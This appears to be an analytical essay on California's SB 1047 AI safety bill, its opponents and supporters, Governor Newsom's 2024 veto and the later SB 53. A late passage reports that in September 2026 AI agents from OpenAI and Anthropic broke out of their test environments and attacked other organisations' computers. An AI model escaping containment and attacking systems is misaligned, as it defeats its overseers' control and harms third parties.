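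Their evidence doesn't support such a firm conclusion. They describe the size of the industry but don't estimate how much of it the bill would drive out. Their figure of 111,259 jobs covers research and development across engineering and the physical and life sciences, not only AI. They also argue that start-ups could not tell whether salaries and data counted towards the $100 million threshold, although the bill had counted only computing costs since 5 June. Wiener replied to Lofgren that similar predictions about the state's privacy law had been wrong.

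### Users' misuse and the size of models

Both before and after the amendments, opponents argued that the state should punish people who misuse a model, not the company that trained it. The eight groups called holding developers responsible for misuse the bill's "fundamental problem", and Andreessen Horowitz noted that federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Such laws deter people who fear prison, but they do much less to deter a foreign government or an attacker who expects to die. The August amendments narrowed developers' responsibility for misuse, but opponents wanted it removed.

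Companies that published their models' weights felt this most strongly. In June, Rob Sherman, a deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, sent Wiener a five-page letter that shared the goal of safe development but objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also argued that the legal risk would discourage companies from keeping their technology open, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a repost of a Politico newsletter. Andrews still counted Meta among the bill's main detractors after it passed.

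Google also wrote a letter in June but does not appear to have published a statement on the amended text. Roll Call (2024) listed Google among the opponents in October.

The open-source groups took a more conciliatory tone. On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) thanked Wiener's staff for their willingness to talk and saw "significant room" for improvement. After the bill passed, Mozilla still warned Newsom of serious harm to open-source AI in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024). The AI Alliance likewise wrote that the concerns it had raised in May "remain".

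In August, CalChamber repeated its spring complaint that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger, and wanted the bill to consider capability instead. The safety exemption had considered capability, but CalChamber had called it impossible to use. A capability test applied after training might have avoided that problem, but it would not have settled which developers had to prepare before training began.

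### Whether catastrophe was speculative

Chamber of Progress, which disputed the danger most directly, held the same view when the Assembly passed the bill as it had in the spring. In the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, policy director Todd O'Boyle compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*.

The eight groups, which included Chamber of Progress, wrote that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. They also cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Both points are weak support for their doubts. The bill was aimed at models larger than any known to exist when Wiener wrote it, so the absence of past disasters is little evidence of whether they are safe. A model also does not need to learn independently to help a person make a weapon.

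Lofgren's doubts left more room for new evidence. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could lead to mass casualties, and ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She allowed that the risks of releasing dangerous models openly might justify the bill's precautions, but thought that "current evidence suggests otherwise". She later said that California's other AI bills had "a firmer evidentiary basis", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Wiener replied that he supported bills on those subjects too, and that California usually considers them one at a time.

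Wiener also rejected the comparison with science fiction, writing that the bill dealt with tangible threats, such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, which OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified. In June, Ari Kagan, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, told the privacy committee that current models did not pose such risks but the next generation might, according to CalMatters. When Assembly member Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there was in waiting, Wiener answered that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media and regretted it.

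Academic critics of the bill disagreed with each other about the dangers of AI. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* on 6 August that the bill would fail to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve", as CalChamber reported. She objected to its effects on universities and small developers, whose work depends on open models. A group of researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California called the forecasting of AI risks unscientific. Both statements predate the amendments, so they don't show what Li or the researchers thought of the final text.

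### Which objections the text met

The table lists the main objections and shows where Anthropic shared them. "Met" means the final text gave objectors what they asked for, whatever the reason for the change.

| What objectors asked for | Who asked | Final text | Did they move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criminal liability for certificates | CalChamber, Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic | Met | Only Anthropic; CalChamber acknowledged the change |
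| No need to prove a model safe before training it | CalChamber | Met, by removing the exemption | No |
| No new regulator | CalChamber | Largely met; an existing agency took over some powers | No |
| Lighter penalties before harm | CalChamber, Anthropic | Partly met; fines narrowed, injunctions kept | Only Anthropic |
| A cost threshold for fine-tuning | Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic | Met | Only Anthropic |
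| No duty to shut down other people's copies | Andreessen Horowitz, Lofgren | Met | No, though Lofgren dropped the complaint |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | CalChamber, Anthropic | Not met | CalChamber no; Anthropic moved anyway |
| No liability for users' misuse | Most opponents | Narrowed, but not removed | No |
| A measure of danger other than size | CalChamber; Mozilla and its co-signers | Not met | No |
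| Wait for settled safety standards | House Democrats, Meta, SIIA and CTA | Not met | No |
| Leave the matter to the federal government | OpenAI, both Chambers of Commerce, SIIA and CTA, Lofgren and Eshoo | Not met | No |
| Do not regulate speculative catastrophes | Chamber of Progress, House Democrats, some academics | Not met | No |

Wiener met or partly met most of the objections to particular clauses. He could not have fully met the last five objections without dropping the requirement that developers of large models guard against future catastrophes. An opponent who held one of those five could therefore have all their narrower objections met and still have a reason to oppose the bill.

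### What each opponent disputed

Most opponents gave several reasons. The next table sorts them by the one they stressed most, with a passage that supports the choice.

| Opponent | Main dispute | In their words | Before and after 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | The risk | "science fiction fantasies" | Same view throughout |
| University researchers | The risk | "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits" | Statement predates the amendments |
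| House Democrats | The timing | Safety methods are "still in their infancy" | Lofgren and Eshoo praised the amendments but stayed opposed |
| US Chamber of Commerce | The timing | The requirements are "premature" | Letter follows the amendments |
| OpenAI | The level of government | Rules must be "shaped and implemented at the federal level" | Letter follows the amendments |
| SIIA and CTA | The level of government | "federally coordinated efforts should remain the backbone" | Opposed throughout |
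| CalChamber | The means | "regulating the technology itself" | Acknowledged two changes, stayed opposed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | The means | Focus on "negative outcomes rather than restricting innovation" | Casado dismissed the amendments |
| Meta | The means | "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" | Still listed as a detractor |
| Mozilla | The means | "a different pathway for getting there" | Same concerns throughout |
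| Fei-Fei Li | The means | "stifle our open-source community" | Article predates the amendments |

The quotation from the House Democrats comes from their 15 August letter, as reported by Roll Call. Mozilla's comes from Joel Burke, a policy analyst there, who told Andrews that Mozilla also wanted AI to be safe. Google published too little for its position to be classified.

The categories overlap most for Lofgren, who disputed all four at different times. Timing and risk are also hard to separate, because someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely will see less reason to hurry. The sorting is based on what opponents argued in public. A company that privately thought the danger was imaginary might have argued about federal jurisdiction instead, as a better way to persuade Wiener and the many legislators who took the danger seriously.

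### Whether anyone changed their mind about the danger

None of these opponents said on record that their beliefs about AI risk had changed. Lofgren and Eshoo praised the amendments but still called the misuse the bill addressed "speculative". Anthropic changed its view of the bill, but it considered catastrophic risk serious both before and after. CalChamber described the risks from small malicious models as very real in March, but in August it called the risk of AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons speculative. It may have meant different dangers, so this is weak evidence that its view had changed.

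The amendments changed penalties and definitions but added no information about what models could do, so it would have been surprising if they had changed anyone's estimate of the danger. Lobbying letters are also poor evidence of such changes, since their writers want to influence a vote and have little reason to admit doubt.

The clearest change of assessment in this correspondence came from an unnamed expert who had tested a model. In a passage on biological weapons, Wiener quoted the expert as finding that AI tools had "gone from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". The expert was judging capability rather than the probability of a catastrophe, but Lofgren had found this kind of evidence lacking.

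### The supporters

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the bill in early August, according to The Markup (2024). In a joint letter with Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, they called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Andrews reported that Bengio also argued in *Fortune* that society does not let drug or aircraft makers judge their own safety, and that he saw no reason to treat AI companies differently.

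Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote. He said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. His company, xAI, was training large models and could have become subject to it. He said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, so the endorsement did not mark a change in his view of the risk.

On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill. Some were from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so not everyone who had worked on those companies' models shared the companies' official positions. The employees warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure.

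Some supporters, including Mowshowitz and Consumer Watchdog, regretted parts of the August amendments, but no prominent supporter publicly turned against the bill, and Mowshowitz still favoured it. Musk and the employees endorsed the bill after it was amended, so they were supporting the weaker version.

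## Newsom's veto and the question of risk beliefs

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to the bill's use of size to decide which models to regulate. He did not mention reasonable care, fines or most of the other provisions that Wiener had rewritten over the summer. The bill's supporters accused him of inventing a reason. He may have doubted the danger, wanted better evidence of it, or vetoed the bill to protect the state's AI industry or his own career.

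### Size and the "false sense of security"

Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He thought smaller, specialised models might prove at least as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

The bill's $100 million floor did exclude small, cheap models, however dangerous they were. Only the whistleblower clause applied to them. It protected employees who reported a dangerous model of any size, but only if they worked for a company that also had a covered model, or for one of that company's contractors. An employee of a start-up whose only product was a small model for designing proteins would have had no protection.

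Wiener had widened this gap in June, when he reassured start-ups by dropping the similarity clause, which had covered some smaller models. Newsom did not mention that change. The clause would not have fully met his objection, because it compared models' performance on common benchmarks, and a specialised model might do badly on general tests but still be dangerous in biology.

The weakest step in Newsom's argument is his conclusion that the bill's incomplete coverage justified a veto. A law that makes large models safer and ignores small ones still leaves the public better off, unless it reassures people so much that they neglect other precautions. Newsom gave no evidence that it would. The veto also meant having no law at all, at least for a year. Wiener responded that developers now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Michigan Public's *California Gov. Newsom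 vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley*.

Michael Cohen, one of several critics quoted by Mowshowitz on thezvi, pointed out that the state could have started with large models and extended the law later. The law Newsom signed a year afterwards, *California SB 53* (2025), took roughly that course. In its findings, the California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

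### Where a system is used

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. A news report quoted by Mowshowitz illustrated what he might have meant by noting that small models sometimes help run electrical grids or handle medical records, while large ones sometimes answer customer-service questions.

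Whether SB 1047 covered a model did not depend on the model's purpose, but the conditions of use could still affect what a developer had to do. The bill's pre-release duties did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, and a developer's tests had to account for safeguards where appropriate. A model available only to vetted researchers might therefore have passed an assessment that it would have failed if anyone could download it.

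The complaint about basic functions is less accurate. The bill placed its duties on the company that trained the model, not on the businesses that used it. A shop that paid to use a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill. The developer would have had to assess the model before release and review its precautions every year, but not separately for each function.

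Newsom had a better case where a company trains a large model for one modest purpose. The duties applied before the company used the model, even internally, for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. Amendments in June had removed the exemption that might have excused a harmless model. A company that spent $150 million on a weather forecasting model would have needed a safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and a yearly audit, although it is hard to see how anyone could use its forecasts as a weapon.

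This reflected a larger disagreement about whether rules on uses can prevent a catastrophe. Such rules suit medical records well, because a hospital knows what it is using a model for and the state can inspect the hospital, but a terrorist will not report his plans to a regulator. *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, gives the hypothetical example of al-Qaeda fine-tuning a Meta model for terrorism. If the state regulated only the user, the rules would work only if al-Qaeda chose to follow them.

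On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 896, which addresses part of this problem by requiring the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. According to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), the emergency office was already working with frontier AI companies to study threats to energy infrastructure, and Newsom told it to examine water suppliers in the coming year and communications soon after.

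Protecting the targets has one clear advantage over regulating developers, because a better-defended water system is safer from every attacker, including one who uses a small model or a foreign model that California can't regulate. Protecting targets does much less against an engineered virus, because there is no single plant or network to defend.

### The missing "empirical trajectory analysis"

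Newsom refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define "empirical trajectory analysis", but his office used the phrase the same day for a study of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. He probably meant research into how fast models were improving and what dangers would follow.

Newsom was right that the Legislature had not based the bill on a study of this kind. In the final text's findings, legislators stated only that future AI "may also have the potential" to create new threats. They took the figure of 10^26 operations from a federal executive order, not from any measurement of when models become dangerous.

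However, the bill would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted. It required developers to test covered models for critical harm and keep detailed records. The Government Operations Agency, in its annual update of the operation counts, would have had to consider how much computing had gone into models already identified as dangerous. Developers would also have had to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, whose "evidence-based approaches" Newsom praised in his veto message.

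Much of this evidence would have stayed private, since the bill required developers to keep their test results but did not require them to publish the results. A governor could reasonably want an independent study first, but that would take time, and supporters thought the state could not wait. In a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Calvin responded that catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly".

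A study of past models can show that the next model will probably be better at biology, but somebody has to test that model to find out whether it can help make a weapon. Newsom did not say what such a study would have to find before he would sign a bill like SB 1047.

### What Newsom accepted and what he left out

Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", that the state should introduce "proactive guardrails", and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve". He also thought a law for California alone might be justified, especially if Congress did not act.

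These passages contradict two prominent opponents of the bill. Chamber of Progress had compared the bill to science fiction, and OpenAI had argued that the federal government should handle the matter. Lofgren still applauded the veto. In the same statement, quoted in The San Francisco Standard's *Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024), she repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level, a position Newsom had just declined to accept.

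The passages also come close to endorsing the bill, which mainly required developers of large models to adopt and follow a safety protocol. But the phrase "bad actors" leaves room for a narrower reading. If it means careless developers, Newsom was asking for the kind of liability that SB 1047 contained. If it means criminals who misuse a model, he was closer to CalChamber and Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted the state to punish misuse and leave developers alone.

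In his veto message, Newsom wrote nothing about the standard of reasonable care, the bill's fines and court orders, the audits, the shutdown duty or open-weight models. He did not mention the Frontier Model Division, which the Legislature had already removed, and he named the Board of Frontier Models only when summarising the bill. He also repeated none of the four misreadings that Brookings had warned him about two days earlier, which concerned the standard of proof, perjury, the "kill switch" and which developers the bill covered.

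The August concessions on liability and enforcement, which took up most of the argument that summer, were unrelated to any reason Newsom gave for the veto. His silence on these provisions does not show that he approved of them.

Wiener had no chance to address those reasons in advance. According to KQED's *California Blinks*, he said the governor's office did not engage with his office while the bill was going through the Legislature, although he himself had met with Andreessen Horowitz and other strong opponents. By contrast, when Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks that same weekend, he wrote that he had offered several amendments and that its backers had not accepted them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

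### The charge of inconsistency

Twelve days before the veto, Newsom said publicly that he worried SB 1047 would have a "chilling effect" on AI development. He vetoed it partly because it covered too few models. His office said the bill "falls short of providing a flexible, comprehensive solution".

Many supporters did not believe this. Mowshowitz asked whether a lower size threshold would have made Newsom more likely to sign, and answered, "Of course not." He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thought there were reasonable arguments against the bill but that this was not one of them. *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* explains that the reason seemed so odd because opponents had feared the bill would cover small models and supporters had promised it would not, so nobody on either side had wanted it vetoed for leaving them out. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*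 called the reasoning "nonsensical" because a broader bill would have had even less chance of becoming law.

The best defence is that Newsom wanted a different test, not a stricter one. A size test can burden a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one, and someone can object to both without contradiction. By the summer, SB 1047 would have placed every duty on a weak model that cost $140 million to train and none on a much more capable one that cost $35 million. On this reading, the chilling effect and the false sense of security both result from the use of size as the test.

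Some people did read Newsom this way. The law firm Orrick, which welcomed the veto, took his concern to be with compliance burdens "untethered to specific, articulated risks" in *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024). Mowshowitz found one commentator, the policy writer Dean Ball, who thought Newsom was sincere at least in his promise to regulate AI further. That promise did not reassure Ball, who feared that rules for each use of AI would be far more onerous than SB 1047.

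This defence makes the veto message coherent, but Newsom treated a threshold based on cost and computing as an alternative to evaluating a system's "actual risks", and SB 1047 used both. It required developers to test models above a certain size, and whether they could release those models depended on the risk of critical harm. Newsom could still have argued that size was a poor way to choose whom to test. But he did not propose another way, and a regulator can't measure the danger of every model before deciding which ones to measure.

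### Newsom's remarks before the veto

Newsom had avoided taking a position for most of the year. When asked about the bill in May, he said lawmakers had to balance calls for regulation against the danger of overdoing it, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. In August he signed an agreement with the chip maker Nvidia to collaborate on AI.

He was more forthcoming on 17 September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He thought that signing the wrong bills over a few years "could have a profound impact" on the state's competitiveness, and he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". Bloomberg also reported that he was weighing which risks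 of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. That is the reporter's paraphrase, but Newsom himself used the word "demonstrable" in the veto message, where he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks to public safety".

At the same conference, Newsom spoke of "a deep sense of responsibility to address some of those more extreme concerns". He said many people shared them, including AI's strongest promoters, and he seemed to include himself. After the veto, the Carnegie Endowment observed that people had often cast SB 1047 as a zero-sum trade-off between innovation and regulation. Newsom described his decision in much the same terms.

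Newsom also seemed undecided. Backstage at the conference, he watched two leaders in the field argue over whether he should sign. In an interview that month, he said it was the kind of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* quotes this remark and another in which he said he wanted regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness".

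Newsom made these remarks before he had a decision to justify, so in that respect they are better evidence of his thinking than the veto message. But he made several of them to a technology industry audience, which he had reason to please. He emphasized economic competition at Dreamforce but barely mentioned it in the veto message. In the message, he noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and referred twice to the risk of holding back innovation, but he did not predict that the bill would drive any company away.

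Some readers have looked for a source for Newsom's phrase "chilling effect." It appears in an opponents' *Open Letter* that asked him for a veto and was collecting signatures the day before he spoke, but the phrase is too common in arguments about regulation to show who had persuaded him.

### Who lobbied him

Newsom had long-standing ties to people who might lose money if California regulated AI heavily. Google's founders were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding, and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, is godfather to his oldest child, according to a 2024 Los Angeles Times article on his hesitation over technology bills. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to help him defeat a recall attempt. One was Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor, who gave $200,000 according to Astral Codex Ten.

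Transformer wrote that Conway had reportedly lobbied hard against the bill, and that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist. In a Politico article on the bill's defeat, Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte similarly reported that opponents had hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom (excerpts reposted in meetrajeshwar, 2024, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*; byline from Center for AI Policy, 2024, *Politico*).

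The amounts companies spent on lobbying are not very informative. Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California's government in the first half of 2024, but that covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047.

Newsom also faced pressure from his own party. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, and London Breed, then the mayor of San Francisco, opposed the bill. A Guardian opinion article, reprinted on the website of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, says Pelosi's statement was probably the bill's "death knell". *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a letter published by the R Street Institute, warned him against following Europe's "tech-skeptical lead". Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song that urged him to "veto the chains that hold us down".

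Supporters lobbied Newsom too. In a letter, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry asked him to sign the bill and stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill. When supporters and opponents agreed on neutral wording for a poll, Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) concluded that the veto was "the result of a tech industry pressure campaign". *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation SB 1047*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported more cautiously that observers considered lobbying and the opposition of members of Congress key factors. The reporting shows that opponents had access to Newsom and good reason to use it, but it documents no promise or threat that decided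 the matter.

Newsom had also acted against the industry's wishes that September by signing a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, which Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress denied that the governor was too close to technology companies and said instead that a healthy technology sector pays for much of the state's budget and social safety net. If O'Boyle was right, Newsom could have vetoed the bill to protect California's economy, without considering his donors.

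### Why the veto alone cannot reveal a belief

A governor weighing a bill like SB 1047 has to consider at least four things: the probability of a catastrophe without the bill (*p*), the share of that risk the bill would remove (*r*), the damage a catastrophe would do (*L*) and the cost of signing (*C*). Signing makes sense if:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage and the bill would remove a tenth of the risk. A governor who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10 percent would value the bill at $100 million, while one who puts it at 0.1 percent would value the bill at $1 million. If both expect the bill to cost the state $500 million in lost business, both will veto it, even though one thinks a catastrophe is a hundred times more likely than the other does.

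A governor may also consider the personal harm from signing, such as lost donors or a harder path to the presidency. One who is unsure of *p* and *r* but expects to learn more within a year may prefer to wait, as long as the danger is unlikely to arrive first. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, described a version of this to KQED. He thought officials who could not predict the bill's effects might have heard so many warnings from industry that a veto seemed safer.

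The veto is therefore consistent with three explanations, which can all be partly true. The table compares what each predicts with what Newsom said and did.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He doubted the catastrophic risks | He would favour laws on present harms and put little effort into preparing for catastrophes | His distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks; the 17 AI bills he signed, mostly on present harms | He wrote that the problem was real, signed SB 896 and later signed a law on catastrophic risk |
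| He accepted the risks but wanted more evidence | He would commission research, then act on it | The expert group he announced with the veto; the 2025 law | He did not say what evidence would be enough or ask Wiener for changes |
| He acted for economic or political reasons | He would reject bills that threatened the industry, whatever danger they addressed | His remarks about dominance and competitiveness; his ties to opponents; his 2025 veto of a chatbot bill | He signed other laws that the industry opposed, and the poll favoured SB 1047 |

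### The expert group

Most of the support for the explanation based on evidence comes from the group Newsom announced with the veto. He asked three academics to help the state develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Cuéllar said in the announcement that frontier AI brought "real risks that require sustained, careful judgment". Li said the state needed to "depend upon scientific evidence".

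Critics objected to the choice of Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her AI start-up. Mowshowitz took her role, together with Newsom's interest in regulating uses, as a sign that the firm had won Newsom over. Newsom might also have appointed the committee only to deflect criticism, and the Los Angeles Times suggested that he was perhaps anticipating criticism when he made the announcement.

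Newsom did follow through. The group produced its report, legislators cited it in the findings of SB 53, and he signed that law in 2025. A committee set up purely for show would probably not have led to a law on the same subject within a year. Legislative staff have generally treated the veto message as sincere. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later summarised it as acknowledging the risks while emphasising the need for evidence.

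### What his later decisions add

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill to keep children away from chatbots that might foreseeably encourage self-harm. He supported its goal but feared it would stop minors from using AI at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025). Technology companies had spent millions on lobbying that year and threatened to leave the state.

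This veto is a useful comparison because the bill did not concern hypothetical catastrophes. As with SB 1047, Newsom praised the bill's aim but rejected its breadth, and much of the industry opposed both bills. He was evidently willing to veto a bill without doubting the danger it addressed, which makes his 2024 veto weaker evidence that he disbelieved in catastrophic risk. The pattern fits either a general dislike of broad rules on technology or a willingness to give way to the industry.

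Of the three explanations, the economic one has the most direct support, because Newsom said at Dreamforce that he did not want California to lose its lead in AI. It is much less clear whether he was thinking of the state's economy, his donors or a campaign for president. The evidence is weakest for the idea that he thought the danger was imaginary. He denied it in writing, and his decisions on infrastructure and on the 2025 law also count against it, although a politician can take such steps without believing that a catastrophe is likely. His public record does not show how much he wanted better evidence for its own sake and how much he wanted a respectable reason to wait.

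Newsom returned to AI safety in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how to require a "kill switch", outside safety evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of the companies' safety frameworks. SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability and yearly independent audits. Newsom said he wanted to act on AI oversight "before it's too late" and had raised the possibility of a special session of the Legislature.

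A governor who had been waiting for a demonstrated risk would have issued this order, since the incidents were the kind of evidence missing in 2024, and so would one who had doubted the danger and then changed his mind. But the attacks also alarmed the public, several industry leaders had just endorsed a slowdown, and CalMatters describes Newsom as a likely candidate for president in 2028. The evidence of danger and the political incentive to respond to it appeared in the same few weeks, so it is unclear from his order which one motivated him.

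## SB 53: the bill Newsom signed a year later

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills on frontier AI. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but largely leaves the quality of the plan to them. SB 53 keeps some features of SB 1047 and drops others, so comparing the two bills gives some evidence of what mattered to Newsom in 2024.

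### The expert group's report

The expert group that Newsom announced with the veto published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles for regulation rather than a draft law. Under its motto, "trust but verify", companies would keep developing frontier models while outsiders would get enough information to check their safety claims.

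The group worked from case studies, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists its main recommendations as evidence-based policymaking, transparency, adverse event reporting and thresholds that adapt over time. In medicine, adverse event reporting means that doctors and manufacturers tell a regulator when a drug harms someone. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says the group's near-term priorities also included whistleblower protection, and describes SB 53 as an attempt to write those priorities into law.

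SB 53 follows the report closely on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, but only partly on thresholds. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that an earlier version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. Legislators also kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations as their measure of danger.

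Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, and added the transparency rules after the report appeared. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a staff analysis for the final Senate vote, lists as sponsors two groups that had also sponsored SB 1047, Economic Security California Action and Encode, and a new one, the Secure AI Project. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The vote on SB 1047 at the same stage was similar, at 30 to 9.

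### The two texts compared

The table compares the SB 1047 text that the California Legislature passed in 2024 with the SB 53 text that became law.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Anyone who trained a covered model, or fine-tuned one above the thresholds | Anyone who trains a frontier model, but most duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
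| Size test | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million; for fine-tuning, at least 3 × 10^25 costing over $10 million | More than 10^26 operations, including later training; general-purpose models only; no cost floor |
| Published safety framework | Required, with tests and safeguards that meet the duty of care | Required of large developers, which must describe their approach to ten topics |
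| Duty of care | Reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and no release while such a risk remained | None in the operative text |
| Liability for catastrophe | Attorney General could seek damages, including punitive damages; other law preserved | No new claim for damages; other law preserved |
| Audits | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | None, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
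| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut down models it controlled | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent, but only after harm or an imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need for harm; large developers only |
| Court orders | Attorney General could seek an injunction over any violation | Only for whistleblowers |
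| Whistleblowers | All employees, and certain contractors and advisers, who reported violations or dangerous models | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents who report violations or a catastrophic danger |

SB 53 uses a revenue threshold to protect start-ups, whereas SB 1047 used a training-cost threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, a start-up with no revenue that trained a $1.4 billion model would have owed every duty in SB 1047, but under SB 53 it doesn't have to write a safety framework. At the same price, a company with $50 billion in revenue that trained an $84 million model would have had no developer's duties under SB 1047, but it has the full set under SB 53.

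The start-up still has to publish basic facts about its model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause on fines covers only large developers, so the Attorney General can't fine the start-up under SB 53 even if it lies. The state might be able to sue it under other laws.

SB 53 also avoids most of the dispute over open-weight models. A frontier developer is one that has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, so a company that spends $12 million fine-tuning a published model falls far short of the threshold. The law has no rules on derivatives and does not expressly require the original developer to guard against what other people do to its weights, but a developer that promises such precautions in its framework must take them.

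The two bills also cover different harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Unlike SB 1047, it includes harm from a model that evades the control of its developer or user. But its clause on cyberattacks covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, while SB 1047 also covered a model that gave a human hacker precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 still covers a model that gives a person expert-level help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

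### A plan the state can enforce but not grade

A large developer's framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using models inside the company. The Legislature did not specify how strict these measures must be. It declared in the law's findings that safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care", but findings do not create duties.

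Under SB 53, a large developer that skips tests it promised in its framework can be fined up to $1 million even if no harm results, but the Attorney General cannot seek a court order requiring the tests. The final SB 1047 would have allowed the order but not the fine. Wiener had largely given up fines before harm in August 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed, restored them.

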